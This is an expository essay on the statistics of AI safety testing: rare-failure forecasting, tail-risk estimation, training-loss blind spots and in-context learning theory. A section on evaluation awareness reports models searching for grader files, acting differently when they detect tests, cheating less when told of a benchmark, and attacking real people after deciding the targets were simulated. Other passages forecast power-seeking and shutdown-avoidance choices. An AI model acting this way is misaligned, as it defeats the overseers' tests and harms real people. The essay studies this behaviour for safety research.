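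Checking work at intermediate points can make an agent more likely to complete a long task. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting the task into short segments and claim that this would raise the success rate to that of a single segment. This is wrong if the agent just does the segments one after another, because all of them still have to succeed. With ten segments and a 90% chance of completing each, the chance of completing the whole task is 35%. If a perfect check allows up to three independent attempts at each segment, it rises to 99%. So a constant hazard prevents an agent from completing long tasks reliably only if it has no good way to check its work and try again.

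### Many attempts and many queries

Low reliability also gives little protection when an agent can make many attempts. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a harmful ten-hour task about once in 1,000 tries. Ten thousand independent tries would produce about ten successes on average.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that answers millions of queries. If each query leads to a harmful answer with probability p, the probability of at least one harmful answer among N queries is

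1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million and N is a million, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The average number of harmful answers is one, but some sets of a million queries contain none and others contain several.

A model with an average failure rate of one in a million might have that same chance of failing on every query, or it might always fail on one query in a million and never on the rest. The table gives the probability of at least one failure in each case.

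| Use of the model | Every query fails one time in a million | One query in a million always fails |
|---|---|---|
| A million random queries, once each | 63% | 63% |
| One random query, a million times | 63% | 0.0001% |
| The worst query, once | 0.0001% | 100% |

When every query is a fresh random draw and the model answers it once, only the average failure rate matters. The average is not enough when people repeat queries or search for ones that produce harmful answers. If the risk is concentrated in one query, an attacker who finds it can use it every time, but a developer can also block it. If the risk is spread evenly across queries, there is no single query to find or block, and anyone who repeats a request often enough will eventually get a harmful answer.

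Ordinary tests reveal little about failures in long tasks or large deployments. A developer who tries 1,000 random queries once each and sees no failure can be 95% confident only that the average failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million queries would still produce about 3,000 failures.

### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring a probability for each query instead of a single pass or fail. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. A model might refuse two requests every time a developer tries them, even though their elicitation probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹².

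The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that the scores have the tail known as a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is then a linear function of ψ when ψ is large. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. That is their forecast for the worst of n queries.

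The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries, 10⁻¹ for 100,000 and about 0.3 for a million. A developer who had never seen the behaviour in testing should therefore expect a million queries to include one that produces it about a third of the time.

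Any finite-sample forecast like this can turn out wrong, which makes it more useful than the theorem that every text has a positive probability. To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability of one specific sentence of harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

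The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the errors were below one power of ten, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. These large errors mostly occur at very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

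One exact sentence is a crude measure, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. Their predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

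They also tried to forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself, under up to 100,000 system prompts (instructions a developer places before a conversation). The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choices on such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

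### Measuring very small probabilities

If a query elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, a developer needs to sample tens of thousands of full answers to estimate that elicitation probability, and has to do this for every query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events.

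They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample k answers x₁, …, x_k from the unsafe version and have a judge model decide which are harmful. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how probable it is under the original model:

p ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here P is the original model's probability for an answer, Q is the unsafe version's, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of these is 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate would draw on about 200 harmful answers in a thousand samples from the unsafe version, while a thousand samples from the original would probably contain none.

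The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. To ensure this, and to keep the two models similar, Angell and colleagues mix the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Importance sampling generally matched these direct measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But some of its estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², are too small for 10,000 direct samples to distinguish from zero.

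Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability was 0.0002 in the original wording and 0.45 in the worst rewording. A developer who measures one wording precisely may therefore still misjudge the risk.

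To forecast risk on unseen queries, they randomly divided the 7,725 rewordings, using 30% for evaluation and the other 70% as a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Using F from the evaluation set, they predicted this chance well at several thresholds. But the simulated deployment was only slightly more than twice the size of the evaluation set. Splitting the data at random also puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, so this was an easier test than predicting the answers to new requests.

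Neither method has yet been tested under the conditions of a large deployment in 2026. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that do not reason before answering. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated had hundreds of thousands of queries, while real services answer billions. Both forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it, and the forecasts then carry no guarantee.

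Extreme-value forecasts can fail even when the distribution of queries stays the same, because they need at least some of the tested queries to carry some risk of failure. If a model always fails on one query in a million and never on any other, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find an elicitation probability of zero for every one of them, and extrapolating from those results could not reveal the failure.

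## What training loss leaves undetermined outside the training distribution

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that affects one query in a million. Training has a similar weakness, because training loss is also an average over sampled contexts. Let P(c) be the probability of a context c in the training distribution, and let ℓ(c) be a model's average log loss on the token that follows it. The expected loss is

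L = Σ_c P(c) · ℓ(c)

A context with P(c) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, whatever the model does there. Two models that agree on all other contexts therefore have the same expected loss, and more data from the same distribution cannot distinguish them. This holds even if one model always refuses a dangerous request in the zero-probability contexts and the other always complies.

If the contexts are rare rather than impossible, the losses differ, but only slightly. Suppose a set of contexts has a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and in those contexts one model takes a harmful action with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.001. The KL divergence between their predictions there is

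0.999 · ln(0.999/0.001) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 6.9 nats

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Averaged over all contexts, this comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token. A held-out sample of 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of containing none of these contexts, in which case the two models' measured losses are identical.

If a type of context has a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each token, a training corpus of ten trillion tokens would include about 10,000 examples of it, which may be enough for a network to learn from. But if the probability were 10⁻¹⁵, there would be only a 1% chance that the corpus contained even one.

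### Equal loss, different behaviour

Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if no amount of data can determine it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply this idea to language models. They trained a transformer on strings such as aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training data and the loss is the same however the model continues it. The model could still follow the first rule by adding bb.

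The transformer never followed the first rule on prompts of this kind before training, but did so 43.7% of the time afterwards. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with extra examples that taught one to follow the rule on such prompts and the other to break it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

The rule-breaking model needed the extra examples, so this does not show that ordinary training would produce it. Ordinary training produced the 43.7% figure, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up, examines how architecture affects such behaviour in several artificial languages.

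In-context learning can depend on a model's predictions in contexts that are possible but very rare. An earlier theorem shows that a perfect predictor of certain artificial documents will infer a task from enough examples in its prompt. Reizinger and colleagues alter that predictor's output at the end of a few long prompts so that a wrong answer becomes the most probable one. Because any particular long prompt is so improbable, the altered model can be arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence. However, the proof allows a different altered model for each prompt length, so it does not show that a single model can fail at every length.

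Even two networks that compute the same function on every input can behave differently after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning updates their weights, which may differ. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Training the larger network in the ordinary way produced different weights with the same pretraining loss, but accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10% between the two versions. A safety test run before fine-tuning could miss such a difference.

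Two models with similar outputs can also have very different internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs such a pair, with a small KL divergence between the two models. An interpretability finding about one model may therefore not hold for another that makes almost the same predictions.

### What generalisation bounds guarantee

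A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, if both come from the same distribution. Many such bounds assume independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on each other. Zekri and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ,

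true error ≤ training error + (B/√N) · √ln(2/δ)

N is the number of training tokens, and B is a constant that grows with the vocabulary size, the final layer's weights and how strongly tokens depend on one another. With an optimistic B of 20, the last term for GPT-3's 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens would be about 0.00005 at 95% confidence.

So few tokens can suffice for a transition matrix with about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries because the average weights each context by its probability in the training distribution, which is practically zero for almost all contexts.

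Nobody can calculate this bound for a real model, because the training error compares the model's predictions with the true probabilities of language, which are unknown. B also has no term for the number of models that training could choose from, so the inequality is guaranteed only for a model fixed before anyone sees the data. A network that memorised the right probabilities for its training contexts but produced nonsense elsewhere would have no training error and a large true error.

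Compression-based bounds avoid both problems. They use ordinary log loss, and they penalise a model for its complexity, measured as the number of bits C needed to write it down. In the simplest version, for independent examples and a loss between 0 and M,

true loss ≤ training loss + M · √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

For a model with a billion parameters of 4 bits each, 20 billion training tokens and M = 12, the last term is about 3.2. If the training loss is 3, the true loss is at most 6.2, which is lower than the 10.8 of a model that picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens. Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from random guessing.

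Earlier bounds treated each document as one example and were non-vacuous only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as an example and gets non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The last term of the simple formula stays the same when parameters and tokens grow in proportion. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) proves bounds that shrink as models grow with the ratio fixed at about 20 tokens per parameter, because larger models' losses vary less and the models appear to store less information per parameter.

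If a model's average error is low, it must also be low on common contexts, but it can be high on rare ones. If the average error is 0.01, the average on contexts that make up a tenth of the training distribution is at most 0.1. In general, an average error of ε allows an average error of up to ε/p on contexts with total probability p. The error here is total variation distance, which never exceeds 1, so an average of 0.00005 allows any behaviour on contexts with total probability 10⁻⁹. To guarantee an error below one half on those contexts, the bound of Zekri and colleagues would require about 6 × 10²¹ training tokens, even with B = 20 and no training error.

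If no context is more than R times as likely under a new distribution as in training, a bound of ε on the average error in training gives a bound of R · ε on the new distribution. But R is infinite if the new distribution includes any context that had probability zero in training. Zekri and colleagues also prove a bound for models that continue a Markov chain given in the prompt. This bound includes a term for the distance between the model and a hypothetical one trained on such chains, and the theorem doesn't limit that distance.

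*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that approximately minimising the loss produces continuations of k tokens that no recurrent network of bounded size can distinguish from real ones. But the texts to be continued come from the training distribution, so a network that tested for a difference only in our rare contexts would find one in about a billionth of its trials.

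### The training distribution after reinforcement learning

Most models in use in 2026 have also gone through reinforcement learning. If D(c) is the probability of a training prompt c, the objective with a KL penalty is

J = Σ_c D(c) · [average reward after c − β · KL after c]

The penalty has the same form as the expected loss, so prompts with D(c) = 0 add nothing to it. It therefore keeps the model close to the original only on the training prompts.

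Reinforcement learning also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to a certain kind of question 70% of the time, because "yes" is correct in 70% of cases. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy answers "yes" every time, or 92% of the time under a KL penalty with β = 0.25. Neither figure is an estimate of how often "yes" follows such questions in any body of text. This is one reason to expect base models to lose their calibration after post-training.

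The penalty preserves some of the original meaning, because two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model. Without a penalty, as in the Olmo 3 runs described earlier, the objective does not determine that ratio.

When developers train an agent, the distribution of contexts also depends on its own actions. An agent that learns early never to delete files will get little further practice at handling an accidental deletion. A model in use in 2026 therefore has no single training distribution. Its weights reflect ordinary text, chosen demonstrations and the situations its earlier versions got into during reinforcement learning.

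Training can still improve behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback worked better on such inputs than fine-tuning on demonstrations, but it produced less diverse answers. Reizinger and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that an inductive bias may be responsible.

Reinforcement learning may also make tests more familiar to a model than real use. If developers train mainly on automatically graded tasks, a safety test may resemble those tasks more closely than a user's request does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes models that search for files such as "grader.py" and reason about what the grader will reward. The rate of awareness of being evaluated was 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models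 trained with reinforcement learning.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers use safety tests to infer how a model will behave in contexts they have not tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for this inference. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent real use, and the model must pass because of a general property rather than because it has learned to pass the tests.

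*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that behaviour in a finite set of tests cannot establish such a general property if the model can react to signs of a test. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it detects those signs can produce identical test results. As an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt indicated evaluation indirectly.

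The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions and gives no probability that a real model is of the second kind. Its definition of evaluation awareness is also so broad that it would include a model that gives shorter answers to shorter prompts, if test prompts tended to be short.

There is better evidence that recent models recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, described its latest results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's news report on those results, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

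That figure alone does not show that the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it might be just as suspicious of real users. If it were suspicious in only 5% of real tasks, and misbehaved only when it was not suspicious, it would misbehave in at most 4% of test episodes but could do so in 95% of real tasks.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's behaviour in production with its behaviour in traditional tests and in simulated deployments, which start from real conversations with identifying details removed. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated deployments were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in production, while the rates in traditional tests were much further off. Some real use looks like a test, for example when users try out a model's abilities or ask for help with school assignments.

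According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another model, Beam, wrote that it might be in a test about as often in its safety tests as in real use, except in the jailbreak test. The report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the comparison misses any such cases.

Whether a test is representative also depends on what makes the model suspect that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the cause is an odd task, and users set equally odd tasks, the same suspicion will arise in real use and the test is still representative. If the cause is an artificial environment, the suspicion will not arise in real use. UK AISI used records of its own staff's work with Claude Code to separate these two causes.

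Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

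Tests make some models' behaviour look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

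A single score for test awareness is therefore of limited use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open models, 24 of which distinguished tests from real use better than chance, and found that a model's ability to detect tests varied independently of how much its behaviour changed. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of the effect's size or direction.

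A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

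### Why wild divergence may be unlikely

Two models with equal training loss can, mathematically, behave in completely different ways outside the training distribution, but training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others. If simple or smooth functions are much more likely, good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour in other contexts.

Studies of smaller networks, reviewed by Reizinger and colleagues, support this. In these studies, networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, and networks that classify strings of bits tend to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. Other networks learn roughly linear functions first and more complicated ones later. What language models learn can also apply well beyond text. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, can be used to compress image patches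 to 43.4% of their original size.

The transformer followed the remaining rule on 43.7% of broken strings, so training gave it some tendency to follow that rule on prompts that the loss ignored, but not a reliable one. Similar prompts don't always produce similar outputs either. Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer.

How much a preference for simplicity would favour a model that always behaves well over one that makes an exception in certain contexts depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the exception. Suppose both models fit the training data equally well, and training favours functions in proportion to 2⁻ᶜ, where C is the length in bits of a function's shortest description. The model with the exception is then about 10¹⁵ times less likely if the exception takes 50 extra bits, but only about a thousand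 times less likely if it takes 10. Nobody knows how closely the training of large models follows this rule.

Training would be unlikely to produce an exception for an arbitrary password unless the data rewarded it, because the exception would need many extra bits. An exception for contexts that do not look like tests may need very few, because a model that can recognise tests already computes most of what the exception requires. A preference for simplicity is therefore weak protection against a model that behaves well only in contexts that look like tests.

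## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Unlike a general preference for simple functions, the Bayesian account of language models yields numerical forecasts, because it specifies which function a trained model should approximate, even in contexts that almost never occurred in training. Text comes from many sources, so a model has to adjust to the source of each text to predict it well. Researchers call this adjustment in-context learning when it comes from examples in the context and the weights stay fixed.

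### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Imagine that each training document comes from a source θ, which occurs with prior probability π(θ) and generates tokens with probabilities P_θ. A predictor gets the tokens so far, c, but not the source. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each source given c is

P(θ | c) = π(θ) · P_θ(c) / Σ_φ π(φ) · P_φ(c)

Averaging the sources' predictions with these weights gives the posterior predictive distribution:

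B(x | c) = Σ_θ P(θ | c) · P_θ(x | c)

Among training documents that begin with c, B(x | c) is the expected share that continue with x. The expected log loss of any predictor Q after c is therefore

Σₓ B(x | c) · [−log Q(x | c)] = H(c) + KL(B ‖ Q)

H(c) is the loss of B and does not depend on Q. The KL divergence is zero only if Q equals B, so B is the only predictor with the lowest expected loss.

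Suppose each sequence consists of tosses of one coin, whose bias (its probability of giving 1) is either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally common. A Bayesian predictor multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four after every 1 and divides them by four after every 0. The table compares this predictor with one for coins whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After n₁ ones in n tosses, the second predictor assigns probability (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 on the next toss.

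| Tosses so far | Odds of bias 0.8 against 0.2 | Probability of 1, two possible biases | Probability of 1, any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 16 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 110 | 4 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 40 ones in 100 | 1 to 10¹² | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two predictors barely differ after two tosses, but they disagree completely about the last row. With two possible biases, only about one training sequence in 860,000 would have exactly 40 ones in its first 100 tosses, so a wrong answer there adds almost nothing to the average loss. To predict what a trained network will do in such a context, we must also assume that it applies the rule it learned from common sequences to rare ones. Only experiments on trained networks can support that assumption.

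### The account for language models

Xie, Liang and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their example is a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". They attribute this to a latent concept, an unobserved property of a text such as its task or speaker. Here it might be the pattern of short biographies, which usually go from name to nationality to occupation.

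The prompt is unlike a biography, because it jumps from a nationality to a new name. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can succeed anyway. They model each concept as a hidden Markov process and assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Each example in the prompt adds evidence for the right concept, while each unnatural join between examples can add a limited amount of misleading evidence. If the examples add more evidence than the joins can remove, the odds in favour of the right concept grow exponentially with the number of examples, and the most probable answer converges to the correct one. With 3 nats of evidence per example and at most 2 nats lost per join, the odds would reach about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1, after ten examples.

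The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data. To see what happens when it isn't, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples when the prompts used those concepts, but in-context learning failed on prompts from five new concepts.

The same experiments show that a network's loss is a poor guide to how well it does this. A 16-layer transformer and an LSTM had almost equal validation losses, 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer answered 85% of the prompts correctly and the LSTM 96%. Reizinger and colleagues also showed that the theorem is fragile, since a negligible change in loss can reverse the answer to a long prompt.

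### Numerical forecasts for small transformers

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) tested how far the Bayesian account can predict a transformer's behaviour when conditions differ from training. For each of several artificial training distributions, Feder and Urbanke calculated the ideal Bayesian predictor, which is given the family of sources and the prior but not the parameters of the current sequence. They measured regret in bits (log loss with base-2 logarithms), where regret is the extra loss compared with a predictor that is also given those parameters.

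Every training sequence had new parameters, so a model could learn only what the sequences had in common. Besides coins, the main families were:

- **Pairs.** Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values follow independent Markov chains. In a harder version with 16 tokens, the table that matches tokens to pairs changes with every sequence.
- **Shared base.** Each of 64 tokens has its own distribution over the next token, but all 64 are variations on one unknown distribution. What follows one token therefore says something about what follows the others.
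- **Uniform base.** This is a control in which the common distribution is known to be uniform, so what follows one token is almost no help with the others.

The models had learned the prior over coin biases as well as the family of distributions. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, a transformer trained on only those biases had a total loss over 256 tosses that was 2.293 bits lower than that of one trained on all biases. The Bayesian calculation predicted a difference of 2.290 bits.

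In the permuted-label test, Feder and Urbanke took a transformer trained on pairs and shuffled the 64 token labels, keeping the new labels fixed throughout each test sequence. Renaming the tokens leaves the sequence as predictable as before. But the ideal predictor for the training family still splits every token into its old pair and fits two independent chains, which no longer describe the data. Its regret cannot fall below the information that the two chains fail to capture, which is 2.237 bits per token for one setting of the sources. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's regret was 2.299 and the transformer's was 2.309. Uniform guessing would give about 2.89, so the transformer captured only a fifth of the structure in the sequence. An ordinary Markov model of the 64 tokens would eventually have learned all of it.

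Three other tests gave similar agreement:

| Test | Ideal predictor (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra regret after one of the two chains changes | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Extra regret after both chains change | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Gain over uniform guessing when a token first appears (shared base) | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Gain from the order of the tokens (shared base) | 0.262 | 0.263 |

For the first two rows, the source changed without warning after 256 tokens, and the figures are from 768 tokens later. Feder and Urbanke list a prediction of 0.345 for two changes, and the measured value is 0.350. The prediction is twice the transformer's measured figure for one change, so only the factor of two comes from the theory. Any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show that factor. The transformer's 0.350 is also close to the ideal predictor's 0.355, which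 is a stricter test.

When a token appears for the first time, the context contains no examples of what follows it. The transformer trained on shared-base sources based its prediction on what had followed other tokens. The one trained on the uniform-base control correctly predicted an almost uniform distribution.

The last row measures whether copying what followed the current token earlier in the sequence improves prediction. Feder and Urbanke compared a normal transformer with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn token frequencies but not transitions. On sources where token order was uninformative, the normal model did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences, again as the theory predicts.

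Small transformers did much worse than the ideal predictor when they had to infer the structure anew in every sequence. The harder version of the pairs task has 259,459,200 essentially different tables, and the ideal predictor averages over all of them. Its regret after 1,024 tokens was 0.038. Two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134, worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, and four times as much training hardly helped. Eight-layer models reached 0.040, but they were about 0.02 bits behind the ideal after 256 tokens, when the evidence about the table was still incomplete. Forecasting a transformer's behaviour from the ideal predictor therefore also requires that the network be large enough to approximate it, and nobody has a formula for how large that is.

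### Task diversity

These models were trained on sequences that each had new parameters. When training instead uses a limited number of distinct tasks, a transformer can be compared with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over exactly the training tasks, while the generalising predictor has a broader prior, the distribution from which those tasks were drawn. By the derivation above, the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. Yet transformers trained on many tasks often behave like the generalising predictor, and the number of tasks (the task diversity) largely determines which predictor they resemble.

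Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with

log(weight of memorising / weight of generalising) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. The complexity estimate comes from compressing each predictor's code and data, and an exponent β sets how strongly complexity counts. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the model generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss can come to outweigh the penalty, and the model then loses its ability to handle new tasks. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed to reach that point.

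Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on three tasks: predicting the next ball from an urn, fitting a noisy linear function, and labelling an item from labelled examples. They fitted only α, β and γ, using some combinations of training time and task diversity, then predicted the transformers' outputs for all combinations, including those not used for fitting. The predictions matched the outputs very closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, 92% agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. These figures are all for sequences from the trained tasks, so they show that the formula tracks a model's strategy during training but are not a direct test of how well it predicts the model's output on new tasks.

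Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, managed without fitted parameters in a version of the urn task. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is a distribution over a vocabulary of K tokens. Learning the topics means estimating D(K − 1) numbers, and the excess loss after training on M tokens is about

D(K − 1) / 2M

With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32, it falls to 0.01 nats at about 800,000 tokens. The generalising rule adds one to each token's count in the context, like the rule for a coin of any bias. The amount of data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on the number of topics, D, so a model learns it first when there are many topics.

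One-layer transformers matched both predictions. With 32 topics and a vocabulary of 64, they did worse on new topics than uniform guessing. With 8,192 topics, they handled new topics about as well as the best possible rule. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that more training data from the same topics must eventually destroy the ability to handle new topics, unless something limits the model's size or training.

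The two theories differ on how long generalisation lasts. Cagnetta and Christensen find that the amount of data at which it ends grows in proportion to the number of topics, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues find that the training time at which it ends grows faster than that. This may be because the experiments differ in how long they train on a given amount of data.

Specialising reduces the amount of context a predictor needs. For mixtures of Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a predictor with the possible chains built in comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, while one that has to estimate the chain from the context needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

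### Tasks outside the trained range

A large number of tasks can still cover a narrow range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range. Their transformers had to infer a linear function from up to 50 examples in the context. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the directions used in training all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction.

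When that angle was well below 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on functions inside the trained range. Above about 120 degrees, they did equally well on every direction, including nearly opposite ones. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training distribution gives zero prior probability to functions outside the training range, so at best it can choose the nearest function inside that range. The transformers did better than this predictor on new functions because they had not learned to match it.

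The result is less striking than the angle suggests, because directions within 120 degrees make up about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions. Ruling out the other 6% improves predictions very little, particularly when ten noiseless examples are enough to determine the function. Using a simple method that works for every direction therefore barely increases training loss. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the trained range covered only 75% of the sphere.

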